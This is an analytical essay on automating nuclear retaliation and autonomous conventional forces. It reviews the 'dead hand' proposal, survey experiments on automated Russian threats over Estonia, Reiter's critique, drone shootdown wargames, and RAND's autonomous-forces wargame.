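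They considered three alternatives and saw serious drawbacks in all of them. The United States could build forces able to absorb a first strike, adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, or place its own missiles close to its adversaries in the hope of pushing them toward arms control. An AI system could instead detect an attack, choose one of the responses the president had approved beforehand, and direct the forces to carry it out.

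Lowther and McGiffin (2024), in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, described the system in more detail. After an election, the new president would review possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warnings faster and remind the president of the earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would match an incoming attack to the closest scenario and authorise the chosen response itself. The president could switch to automatic during a crisis and tell the adversary. The argument begins with lost time, but the system it proposes would also let the president make a threat binding.

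Supporters of automatic retaliation also hope it would lead to better decisions. A president might have less than ten minutes to choose a response, and presidents do not take part in the regular exercises. Deciding in peacetime would allow some time for thought. But a president could also plan in peacetime and join the exercises without giving a machine the power to launch.

In *Whither Skynet?* (2019), Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, disputes the premise that Russia's new weapons leave the United States much less time to respond. Over a long flight, he points out, hypersonic glide vehicles are slower than ordinary intercontinental missiles. Poseidon could threaten ports but not the nuclear command headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast could surprise Washington, but that has been true for decades. With this last point, O'Brien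 concedes that the danger exists and shows only that the United States has faced it before.

O'Brien's other main objection is that a machine would have to work with unreliable information. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that is world champion at the board game Go, but Go players can see every piece, whereas in a nuclear crisis an adversary would feed false data to American sensors and might destroy some of them. O'Brien doubts that a machine would cope with this better than people, and suggests simpler precautions: mobile command posts, backup communications, sealed instructions for submarine commanders, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air.

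Horowitz told Field that the proposal would also suffer from automation bias and a lack of real attacks to learn from. His most basic objection was that the United States doesn't need it, because a country with secure second-strike forces can always retaliate later. According to Field, Lowther and McGiffin reply that a country launches a second strike only after suffering a first. That is true, but if deterrence failed, automatic retaliation would not stop the first strike either.

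Replying to critics in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) complained that they had attacked a straw man, since AI was only one of four options. He added that people expect perfection from AI but tolerate stress, bias and groupthink in humans, and that safety in either case comes from several layers of checks. As one such check, the 2024 version requires several algorithms of different designs to all agree before the system passes on an assessment. If they disagree, a human steps in.

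This check would prevent the system from responding automatically to some real attacks. If three independent algorithms each recognised 95% of real attacks, all three would agree on only about 86% of them. For the other 14%, the system would need the human it was supposed to replace, who might be dead. Algorithms with the same weaknesses would agree more often, but they would also make the same mistakes.

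The proposal also gives up Perimeter's best feature, which is that it might help a leader wait when a warning could be false. Lowther and McGiffin say their system would serve a similar purpose to Perimeter, which they credit with letting Soviet leaders ride out a first strike. But in automatic mode their system could respond to missiles still in flight, whereas most accounts say Perimeter waits for an explosion. A false warning could therefore cause their system to launch a nuclear attack.

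### Do insecure states take more risks with AI?

The American government has not adopted the idea. Horowitz explains this by arguing that the more confident a nuclear-armed state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. A confident state gains little from a faster or more automatic response and would still risk an accident, while a state that expects to lose its weapons or leaders may accept that risk. He expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than the United States does.

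If he is right, the two accounts of automation are linked. One country's progress in tracking missiles would lead its rival to launch sooner, delegate more or build machines that nobody can recall. The first country could therefore make nuclear war by mistake more likely without changing its own launch procedures.

The Soviet Union had a huge arsenal in the 1980s, but its leaders feared a strike that would kill them before they could order retaliation. Perimeter therefore fits the theory only if second-strike capability includes the ability to give that order. Russia's interest in Poseidon fits too, although Horowitz also links it to Russia's conventional weakness, which makes the country rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a conflict.

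Horowitz himself raises a rival explanation that also fits Russia and North Korea. Autocrats often distrust their own soldiers, and a machine reduces the number of people who could disobey a launch order or join a coup. Both countries are autocracies that may also fear a disarming strike, so their behaviour cannot show which motive matters more.

Horowitz calls his claim an empirical question, and China may offer the best test. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a forecast that China's arsenal will grow from roughly 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035. If the larger force makes Chinese leaders more confident, Horowitz's theory predicts that they will become less interested in risky automation. But if they want automation because they distrust their soldiers, a larger force would not change their reasons. A democracy with a vulnerable arsenal would be another useful comparison.

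Researchers would need to measure a state's confidence separately from its automation. If they treated a risky system as proof that its owner felt insecure, no case could count against the theory. Military journals might help, since Russian analysts have argued there for years about how vulnerable their forces are. Evidence about the systems themselves will be harder to get. Perimeter had existed for a quarter of a century before the Russian commander publicly confirmed that it was on duty, and a government that automates its forces out of fear may be just as slow to admit it.

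## Automated nuclear threats and whether leaders would give up control

There is no clear historical case of a government using an automatic launch system to threaten a rival, so Schwartz and Horowitz used survey experiments to study how people respond to such a threat. They described an imaginary crisis to members of the British public and Parliament, and varied whether Vladimir Putin or a machine controlled the launch. The experiments did not test whether a leader would make such a threat, and the political scientist Dan Reiter argues in *Untied Hands* (2025) that leaders would refuse.

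### A threat over Estonia

The experiments bear on an old disagreement about nuclear blackmail. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann concluded in 2017, from statistics and case studies, that nuclear weapons do little for a state except in self-defence, because threats to use them offensively are hard to believe. Sceptics count the Kargil War as a failed attempt at blackmail, since Pakistan's arsenal did not make India accept the changed situation in Kashmir. Others think a state can make such threats work by raising the risk of nuclear war.

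Schwartz and Horowitz develop this second view. A computer takes no account of how ruinous a nuclear strike would be for its owner unless its programmers make it do so. They predicted that if a Russian threat were automated, people would think Russia more likely to carry it out and would be more willing to back down. They also predicted two kinds of side effect. People would think an accident more likely, and they would fear Russia more, favour military spending more and favour nuclear disarmament less.

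The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Putin still leads Russia, and Russian troops have invaded Estonia. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, he announces that AI systems will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, and in the automated version the system is on.

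The two versions differ in what triggers a strike as well as in who decides. Putin's threat concerns attacks on Russian forces in Estonia, but the machine's trigger, read literally, covers any NATO missile launch and any deployment of strike aircraft. A careful participant could have thought the machine was more likely to fire, and more likely to fire by mistake, simply because its trigger was broader.

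### What the public and MPs answered

In September 2023, 800 British adults took the first survey. *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of the article, reports that they all began with a vaguer scenario in which Putin warned NATO off without mentioning nuclear weapons. About half then read each of the nuclear threats. Those who read that a machine would control the launch put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher, on average, than those who read the other threat. In the machine-control group, 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 10.9% in the other group.

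Support for crossing the line was still between 42% and 47%. The automated threat also had no significant effect on fear of Russia, or on views about military spending and disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that any explicit nuclear threat, automated or not, moves these opinions about as far as they will go.

A second survey, of about 1,060 people in February 2024, left out the sentences saying that a computer or Putin would make the final decision, because a real automated system might include an override. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but the effect on their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. The estimate was in the same direction as before, so the survey may have been too imprecise to detect an effect. Participants may also have assumed that Putin could call off the launch, in which case the commitment account would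 predict a weaker effect.

In October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament (MPs) answered a version with the softer wording through the polling company YouGov. Because the sample was small, every MP read both nuclear threats, in random order. Support for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automated, a net change of roughly ten people. But the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both cases.

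| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change (38.5% to 39.1%) |
| Willingness to back down | Up | No significant change | Up |
| Perceived chance of a mistaken launch if NATO does not cross the line | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change (26.3% to 28.2%) |

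In an August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz write that the research found automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, but only the 2023 survey found both effects.

Schwartz and Horowitz report that in the 2023 survey, support for crossing the line was 54% after a vague warning and 45% after an explicit nuclear threat, automated or not. Among MPs, an explicit threat under Putin's control raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about four points compared with the vague warning, and automating the threat added less than one more. On a seven-point scale of willingness to back down, the explicit threat added 0.39 and automation another 0.18. A leader could therefore get most of the effect by making the threat explicit, without building a machine that might fire by mistake.

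However, explicit threats had a drawback for the leader making them, because they made the public more afraid of Russia and more supportive of a significant increase in defence spending. Automation did not measurably add to these effects, so a leader who had already decided to make an explicit nuclear threat would find little reason in these surveys not to automate it.

### Why MPs might back down

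The MPs' answers do not fit the theory well. According to the theory, people back down because they think the other side is more likely to carry out its threat, but the MPs became more willing to back down without thinking this. Even in the 2023 survey, Schwartz and Horowitz attribute only a little over a quarter of automation's effect on backing down to the threat seeming more credible.

They suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was in control, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. They compare this to Pascal's Wager, the argument that believing in God is safer than risking eternal damnation, even if God's existence seems unlikely. An MP whose best guess was 39% whether a human or a machine was in control might worry more about the worst case when less sure of that guess.

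This explanation is plausible, but it requires MPs to dislike unknown odds more than known ones, as many people do. Suppose an MP thinks the chance of nuclear use is equally likely to be 20% or 60%. If the MP cared only about the average, they would treat this the same as a firm estimate of 40%. The survey did not ask MPs how confident they were, so it cannot show whether the explanation is correct.

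The second explanation, a political one, is that an MP who wanted to stay out of the war might find it easier to justify this to voters by pointing to an unprecedented doomsday system. The machine would then help Russia by giving its opponents an excuse to back down, even if it didn't make the threat more believable. If so, a British government could weaken the effect by preparing the public for such a threat. However, some members of the public, who had no voters to answer to, also became more willing to back down in 2023.

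A third possibility is that the difference arose by chance. A difference this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time, but Schwartz and Horowitz compared three outcomes among the MPs. A strict correction for that would raise the figure to about 6%, just above the usual cut-off of 5%. The correction is less necessary because they registered their predictions beforehand. A larger survey of legislators would be the best way to test whether the difference is real.

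### Whether fear of accidents helps the threatener

Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that fear of an accident could help the state making the threat. As the earlier example of the province showed, this fear helps only if backing down ends the danger. But the surveys measured the perceived risk of a mistaken launch even if NATO did not cross the line, and that risk makes backing down less attractive. In the 2023 survey, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crossed the line (*p*) by 12.3 points and the perceived chance of a mistaken launch (*q*) by more than 13, so the gap between them shrank slightly. People comparing the two risks would have had no more reason to back down from the automated system than from Putin.

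They were still more willing to do so. They may have assumed that Russia would switch the system off once NATO backed down, although this isn't stated in the scenario. Or they may have recoiled from a frightening situation without comparing the two risks.

The other two groups give the suggestion little support. In 2024 the public thought accidents more likely with the automated system, but their willingness to back down did not change significantly. MPs became more willing to back down without thinking accidents more likely. Fear of accidents therefore cannot be the main reason the MPs changed their minds, though it may have influenced the public in 2023. Researchers could test the suggestion directly by telling some participants that Russia had promised to switch off the system if NATO stayed out, and others that it would stay on for as long as Russian troops were in Estonia.

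Schwartz and Horowitz think MPs may have been less worried about accidents because they trusted a government to test such a system thoroughly before using it. If leaders of nuclear-armed states think the same way, fear of accidents would discourage automation less than public opinion suggests.

### From survey answers to a crisis

The intelligence agencies' confirmation removes the hardest problem for a government that wants to make such a threat, which is convincing its rival that the machine exists and has no override. If participants had thought there was only a 50% chance that the system was on, and had otherwise treated the threat like an ordinary one from Putin, the 12.3-point effect would have fallen to about six points. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that doubt could make the threat less effective, but leave the size of the reduction to future research. They add that a claim to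 have switched on such a system may be harder to believe when the stakes are low, especially if the state is trying to gain something rather than defend itself.

The surveys also asked individuals for an immediate opinion, whereas a real decision about Estonia would involve a prime minister, military advisers and more than two dozen allies. The public's views could still matter, since in experiments members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use force when the public favoured it. Elites and the public also tend to respond similarly to experiments. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, a review of 162 paired experiments found effects in the same direction more than 98% of the time. However, British MPs and the British public responded differently on nuclear credibility.

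The MPs may not have meant these percentages literally. An MP who believed there was a 39% chance of nuclear use, and weighed the options as in the earlier example of the province, would favour crossing the line only if defending Estonia were worth nearly two-thirds as much as avoiding the nuclear strike. Some MPs may value NATO's promise that highly, or expect Russia to use a single small weapon. Others may have chosen a number to express general alarm.

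Governments sometimes have to act on estimates this high. American intelligence agencies at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50% if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. The Biden administration set up task forces and ran simulations to plan a response. A cabinet facing an automated threat would probably also look for options that a survey does not offer, such as trying to disable the system's sensors or helping Estonia in ways that would not trigger it.

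### Reiter's objection

Even if an automated threat would work, a leader might not want to make one. Reiter argues in the *Introduction* (2025) to his book that tying hands makes a threat more believable but reduces flexibility, and that leaders value flexibility more because it keeps them out of "the wrong war". When they want to look determined, they prefer to sink costs, which leaves them free to back down. They tie their hands only in narrow circumstances, and even then they do so as loosely as they can.

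Reiter thinks leaders avoid some ways of tying their own hands precisely because these would work, leaving no way out. His argument is therefore compatible with a finding that people would back down from a machine. He disagrees with Schwartz and Horowitz about how likely anyone is to build one. They concede that leaders may be reluctant to give up control, but think the benefits might tempt some of them.

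Their own results give a leader good reason to hesitate. In the earlier example, a machine that was certain to respond was a bad choice if the chance of the rival crossing the line anyway exceeded about 1%. Even if the prize were worth half as much as avoiding nuclear war, the limit would be about 33%. In the 2023 survey, at least 42% of people supported crossing the line despite the threat. These answers are far from the near-certainty of success that the machine's owner would need, although public support is not the same as the chance that NATO would act. If Putin kept the decision for himself and NATO crossed the line, he could still choose not to fire.

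Reiter supports his argument with evidence about several other ways of tying hands:

- **Alliances.** Every alliance treaty since 1945 contains wording that lets members stay out of a war without breaking the treaty.
- **Small forces abroad.** Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not send troops to Europe to force themselves into a war, contrary to Schelling's description of those troops as a trip wire.
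- **Brinkmanship.** States do not deliberately create a risk of unintended war to win concessions.

The third claim is the most important for automated weapons, because deploying a machine that might fire by mistake is a form of brinkmanship. In the chapter *Brinkmanship* (2025), Reiter finds that crises since 1945 have almost never escalated to war inadvertently. In the few cases where they did, no state had created the risk on purpose to make a commitment more credible. He argues that leaders in the crises over Berlin, the Taiwan Straits and Cuba were willing and able to control the risks.

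In another chapter, *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls* (2025), Reiter concludes that states are deeply averse to letting a computer start a war and that none has done so, including the Soviet Union. The treaties make this more plausible, since leaders who insist on a loophole in a written promise are unlikely to want a machine that has none. A state could have built a simple automatic trigger in the 1980s, so the lack of a confirmed example four decades later also suggests reluctance rather than inability. However, governments' secrecy about their launch systems weakens this evidence.

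Gleditsch, who reviewed the book for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, finds its case persuasive and calls it a reminder to test theories against data, however compelling the theories seem.

### What a record of human control can show

The same evidence also challenges the speed account. If crises almost never slip out of control, faster machines may be adding to a very small risk. In *Conclusions* (2025), Reiter calls for a complete reassessment of crisis stability. He has also applied the argument to conflicts in 2025, when fighting between India and Pakistan stopped far short of nuclear war and Iran retaliated against the United States by attacking a base that it knew had missile defences.

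Reiter writes that the conflicts did not escalate because the governments did not want them to and had the means to prevent it. Automation could remove some of those means. He also writes that better aerial reconnaissance and electronic communications made inadvertent escalation much less likely after 1945. If technology could reduce the risk so much, other technology might raise it again.

A good record is also weaker evidence when the disaster is very rare. If there had been 50 serious crises between nuclear powers, each with a 1% chance of ending in an accidental nuclear war, the chance of getting through all 50 would still be about 60%. The record can rule out that such crises are extremely dangerous, but not that they carry a risk most people would find unacceptable.

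Selection effects raise another difficulty. If targets of dangerous threats usually give in before anything goes wrong, brinkmanship could be common and successful without causing any accidental wars. To address this objection, Reiter searched two datasets of all attempts at coercion involving nuclear-armed states for cases in which fear of inadvertent escalation made a government give way. He found only one partial example, the Cuban Missile Crisis.

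This is a good answer for threats that states have made in public crises. It is less complete for deterrence, because a rival that never challenges a threat may leave no crisis to record. A dataset of past coercion also contains no automated threats, so it cannot show how governments would respond to one. The surveys by Schwartz and Horowitz can test responses to a threat that nobody has made, but their respondents have nothing at stake, unlike the leaders in Reiter's cases.

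Perimeter is the obvious challenge to Reiter's claim about machines. Schwartz and Horowitz call it semi-autonomous and cite it as a precedent for states adopting automated launch systems. Reiter replies that Perimeter did not give computers the ability to start a nuclear war. He is right if officers in the bunker made the final decision, as most accounts say.

Perimeter still shows that leaders will give up some control when they have a strong enough reason. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also delegated authority to use nuclear weapons in various circumstances, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. In each case the authority went to people, who could still refuse. The Soviet leadership kept Perimeter secret, so it cannot have built the system mainly to impress the United States. If Perimeter had been fully automatic, it would have contradicted Reiter's broader claim that no state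 has let a computer start a war, but not his claim that states do not automate launches to make threats credible.

A computer can also influence a decision about war even if it cannot launch weapons. The Soviet Union used a program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike, but gave it selective data that tended to confirm existing fears. Schwartz and Horowitz write that this bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

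### Weak arsenals and distrusted officers

Reiter's cases come mainly from the Cold War and focus on the United States and the Soviet Union, which had large nuclear arsenals for most of that period. A leader with a small, exposed arsenal faces a different choice. A leader who expects an enemy to kill him in the first minutes of a war gives up little flexibility by letting a machine retaliate after his death, because he would not be alive to use it.

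Schwartz and Horowitz raise this possibility for states without a secure second-strike capability. Reiter also allows for it, since he expects leaders to tie their hands more readily when credibility matters more to them than flexibility. But such a machine would retaliate for a nuclear attack, while Russia uses the one in the Estonia scenario to protect a conquest. Russia has a large arsenal, and Putin would probably still be alive to regret the launch. Reiter's objection is therefore strongest against the scenario that the surveys describe.

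The type of government could also matter. James Fearon argued in 1994 that democratic leaders suffer more politically for backing down from a public threat, which makes their threats more credible. An autocrat who cannot rely on voters to punish him might have more use for an automated system that makes his threats credible. The difference may be small, however. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research showing that autocrats also face some consequences for breaking their word. Gleditsch thinks scholars should worry if they cannot find clear cases of any leader suffering for doing so.

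Public opinion might restrain a democracy more directly. Surveys find strong opposition to lethal autonomous weapons, so an elected government that announced an automatic nuclear launch system might face a backlash at home. An autocrat could more easily ignore a backlash, or build the system without telling the public.

Distrust of officers gives autocrats a further motive to automate nuclear launch, which Horowitz has suggested for Russia and North Korea. If only the ruler can order a launch, an enemy may be able to prevent retaliation by killing him, but officers given that power in advance may use it without permission or turn it against him. A machine would seem to solve both problems, since it can retaliate after his death and has no political ambitions.

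A ruler who automated his nuclear threats would still have to trust the people who programmed and maintained the system. An engineer could install a secret override or sabotage the trigger, and plotters who captured the controls could threaten the ruler's foreign enemies in his place. A ruler reluctant to share power with his generals may be just as reluctant to hand it to a system he cannot stop.

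For now, the argument about distrust rests more on reasoning than on cases. Perimeter, the best-documented case, counts somewhat against it, because the Soviet Union, an autocracy, considered a fully automatic system but apparently chose to rely on a few officers instead.

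## What crewless and autonomous conventional forces signal

Governments have been much more willing to remove people from conventional forces than from the decision to launch nuclear weapons. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) counts more than 80 countries that operate aerial drones. Many of these aircraft are crewless but not autonomous, because a pilot on the ground flies them and decides whether to fire. A state that removes the crew changes what it risks by sending an aircraft into a crisis, and if it also hands decisions to software, it changes who would have to be persuaded to hold fire.

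### Tripwires without troops

The tripwire Schelling described works because an attacker would have to kill soldiers, and their deaths would press their government to respond. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks 2023) gives the example of the army brigade the United States sent to West Berlin in 1961. Reiter, however, doubts that leaders deploy troops as tripwires.

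If drones replaced the brigade, an attacker could destroy the whole force without killing anyone, and the government that owned it could treat the attack as a loss of equipment. In Fearon's terms, sending the drones would still sink costs but would do little to tie the government's hands.

Sacks describes another kind of tripwire, in which software carries out the response. A state blockades a stretch of sea with autonomous weapons programmed to attack any foreign craft that comes within a set distance. As crewed enemy ships approach, the state tells the enemy that it has switched the weapons to autonomous mode. The deterrent effect depends on whether the weapons work predictably and whether the enemy knows that they do.

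| | Enemy has received a clear signal | Enemy has not |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons respond predictably | Tripwire deterrence | Single-side uncertainty |
| Weapons are untested or unreliable | Tripwire bluff | Brinkmanship deterrence |

Sacks considers tripwire deterrence the most stable of the four because both sides know what will happen at the line. It is hard to achieve because an approaching captain, like a government facing an automatic nuclear threat, can see the weapons but not their settings. The distance rule could also make the weapons fire on a ship that crossed the line only because its steering was broken.

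The automatic blockade also commits its owner to less than the brigade did. Soldiers' deaths pressure a government to send the rest of its army, whereas the software commits only the weapons it controls. After those weapons have fired, the owner's leaders can still decide against a wider war. But the weapons may have killed enemy sailors, which would pressure the other government to retaliate.

### Cheap to lose and cheap to sustain

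In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019) argues that sending machines is poor evidence of resolve, meaning a state's willingness to accept losses to get its way. He starts from the theory that wars happen partly because rivals disagree about who would win and who would hold out longer. Fighting gives them information about both. A battle between robots would show whose robots were better, but losing only equipment would not show that a state would accept deaths. Its rival might even conclude that it cared too little about the dispute to risk lives.

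Gartzke therefore expects automation to make conflicts more frequent but less decisive. The loser of a robot battle can build more robots instead of giving in. He also expects attacks on civilians to become more tempting, because an enemy that finds no soldiers on the battlefield must find another way to inflict painful losses. He cites President Clinton's withdrawal from Somalia after a warlord's forces killed 18 Americans. Gartzke acknowledges that no war has ever been fought without human combatants, so these are deductions.

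The political scientist Amy Zegart comes close to the opposite conclusion. In a 2014 Hoover Institution essay, she argued that cheap signals might coerce an enemy better than "boots on the ground". Stanford University's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* summarises her later research, in which she argues that as wars grow longer, the test of resolve is whether a state can keep fighting. Drones make a threat to continue believable because they cost so little to use. They also make precise punishment more certain, which could change how an adversary thinks about the threat.

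Zegart surveyed 259 experienced foreign officers studying at two American military colleges between 2015 and 2017, and concluded that costly signals are less credible than theorists assumed. The survey is evidence of what officers believe, but it does not show how governments have responded to drone threats. She limits the argument to states with armed drones that confront states without them, and by drones she means crewless fighter jets, which were still in development.

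The two arguments are easier to compare with numbers. Suppose a state will fight until its losses equal the value of the prize, and that it loses 10 a month in a crewed campaign and 1 a month in a drone campaign.

| | Prize worth 100 to the state | Prize worth 5 to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed campaign | 10 months | Half a month |
| Drone campaign | 100 months | 5 months |

Suppose a state with little interest in a prize would fight for one month with crewed forces but five months with drones. If a state sends crewed forces and is still fighting after a month, its enemy can infer that it wants the prize badly. If it sends drones, the enemy cannot tell for five months. Gartzke's point is that sending drones therefore reveals less about how much a state cares. Zegart's is that a state also needs to care less for its threat to work, because an enemy able to hold out for only four months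 could outlast the less interested state's crewed forces but not its drones.

The advantage Zegart describes shrinks if the enemy also has drones, because both sides can then keep fighting for years. This case is closer to the indecisive conflict Gartzke expects and more relevant to confrontations between nuclear powers.

In exercises that Lin-Greenberg described to Military Times (*Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?*, 2019), officers could choose between a B-2 bomber and a similar uncrewed aircraft. They sometimes chose the B-2 because its crew showed "skin in the game". Many teams asked to send both, the B-2 to show resolve and the uncrewed aircraft to show capability.

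### Losing a machine instead of a crew

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia launched air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg opens his article with this contrast, but Russia might have reacted more strongly to any second incident, so he designed wargames in which only the aircraft differed.

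He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team played American military planners and had 30 minutes to respond after a fictional state called Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft flying over a US ally. Four teams read that it was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died.

| Result | Teams that lost a drone | Teams that lost a crew |
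|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Planned a recovery operation | 1 of 4, only "if easy" | 2 of 3 |
| Worried that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation | 4 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 |

If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, there was a 1 in 35 chance (about 3%) that random assignment would give exactly those three teams the crewed aircraft. The difference is therefore unlikely to be luck, though seven teams are too few to measure its size.

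The discussions help explain the result. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one suggested sending Katunia a bill. After the crew's deaths, an army colonel said, "The gloves are off." But both groups reasoned mostly about preventing another attack. The drone teams still proposed diplomatic protests, higher alert levels and shows of force, and one of them threatened to strike if Katunia attacked again.

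The two scenarios differed in deaths and cost as well as in whether the aircraft had a crew. Four people died in the crewed scenario, and an MC-12 costs about $17 million, compared with just over $4 million for a Predator. Lin-Greenberg addressed the difference in deaths in a survey of 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited air strike. They favoured stronger responses to the loss of a crewed aircraft even when the pilot had been rescued or captured.

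The price of the lost equipment seems to have mattered little, since the teams that lost a crew never mentioned money. In 2019 Iran shot down an American naval drone worth $130 million. President Trump said, "We had nobody in the drone," and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

A drone has no crew, so its loss is easier to contain, but this also makes it a poor tripwire. A state that wants to convince a rival that it would fight over a border has reason to send people there. If it only wants to watch the border without being drawn into a war, drones are safer.

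That safety could encourage more incidents. Leaders may start more confrontations when they can do so without endangering their own personnel, according to *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's report of a talk by Lin-Greenberg. In another wargame, he found that players were also more willing to shoot down a rival's drones. Suppose the chance that a shootdown leads to a strike falls from 60% to 10% when the aircraft is a drone. The expected number of strikes would still rise if shootdowns became more than six times as common. Lin-Greenberg adds that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response, particularly from a state with few drones.

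### Machines that decide in RAND's wargame

People made all the decisions in Lin-Greenberg's games. RAND ran a wargame in which the forces on both sides could act autonomously, and published the results in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. The game was set in a future in which China dominated East Asia and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, published an account of the main moves:

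1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. An American cyberattack cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the central AI system that supported Chinese decisions. This had little effect because the carrier was not very modern.
2. Japan and the United States held a joint exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy. China only watched.
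3. China's AI directed a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American side could not see the point, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and a crewless cargo ship was sunk.
5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down their crewless aircraft.
6. Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game.
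7. China launched a full-scale missile attack on the two fleets. They suffered damage and casualties and withdrew, and China declared victory.

The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong recalls that the designers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. Then the submarine's crew died, and "it was a different game after that," she says. This fits Lin-Greenberg's finding that deaths change how people respond, although the players here also had to deal with earlier events in the game.

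RAND's findings support both accounts of automation. Players changed their weapons' autonomy settings to signal resolve and commitment, as the commitment account predicts. RAND also found that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

The exercise around the Senkaku Islands shows that setting missile defences to fire autonomously may achieve little. It commits their owner to shoot at incoming missiles, which the owner would probably do anyway. China could avoid triggering the defences by putting pressure on Japan elsewhere, and its next move was to blockade a port. To stop that, players would have needed a commitment triggered by something other than incoming missiles.

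The sequence of moves also supports the speed account less than RAND's summary does. Japan and the United States sank the submarine after deciding that China's behaviour had become unacceptable. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation attributes the escalation partly to the machines' obscure reasoning and partly to the low psychological barrier to attacking something without a crew. China may have thought its attacks were low-risk because they killed nobody, while its opponents saw a campaign they had to stop. A slow computer that recommended the same puzzling blockade could have caused the same misunderstanding. Speed may have mattered more within individual moves, such as the attack on the crewless aircraft, than in the decisions between them.

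RAND also concluded that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, which was roughly how Japan and the United States operated. It is more likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire, which was closer to China's arrangement. But the first arrangement left Japan and the United States reacting to China's moves, so a government might abandon it under pressure even if it were safer.

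RAND also concluded that crewed forces may be better for deterrence, which supports Gartzke. But it found that an ally might not see replacing crewed forces with crewless ones as a weaker commitment. Both can be true because an ally may judge a promise by the capability behind it, while an enemy looks for signs that the promise will be kept.

A single exploratory game can show that a sequence of events is possible, but it gives little evidence of how likely that sequence is, because an outcome that would occur in only 5% of games could still appear in the first. RAND's account describes no matching game in which people controlled everything, so readers cannot tell how much escalation the machines added. Lin-Greenberg warns that low stakes and short timetables may make players take more risks than they would in a real crisis. *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*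 (Heath, 2023) argues that games designed to simulate combat are particularly unsuited to questions about deterrence and controlling escalation.

Wong values games for exposing what planners have overlooked. She cites Schelling's remark that even intelligent people cannot list the things that have not occurred to them. The one-ship blockade is a good example, since a planner worried about machines acting too fast might never have considered one that acted slowly and in ways that made no sense to the other side.

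### Conventional strikes on shared sensors and networks

An attack can also be misunderstood because of what it hits. Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Escalation Workshop* notes that the United States operates two radars in Japan to detect missile launches and, according to credible media reports, also uses their data to defend the American homeland against missiles. In a war over Taiwan, China might destroy the radars to make its conventional missiles more effective against American bases. But a government planning a nuclear attack on the United States might also want to destroy them first, so officials in Washington would have to decide which purpose the attack served.

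Their answer should depend on how normal they think such a strike would be in a conventional war. Suppose they believe there is a 1% chance that China is preparing a nuclear attack, and that 90% of nuclear attacks would begin by destroying the radars. The table uses Bayes' rule, as in the earlier false-alarm example.

| Chance that China would destroy the radars in a purely conventional war | Chance of a nuclear attack, given that the radars have been destroyed |
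|---|---|
| 30% | 3% |
| 1% | 48% |

The same strike is far more alarming to a government that did not expect it. China could reduce the danger by announcing in advance that it regarded the radars as conventional targets, but it would then be telling the United States what to protect.

Even officials who correctly judged the strike to be conventional would have lost an independent check on later warnings, so they might have to choose between acting on a single uncertain report and waiting.

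Automation gives an attacker more of these shared systems to hit. *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance* (Ariga, 2026) describes how a warning of a missile launch over the Korean Peninsula would probably pass through automated processing, software that combines data from several sensors, and several networks before reaching a person. Each layer speeds up the warning but can also be attacked. A cyberattack meant to blind conventional missile defences might therefore also interrupt a nuclear warning.

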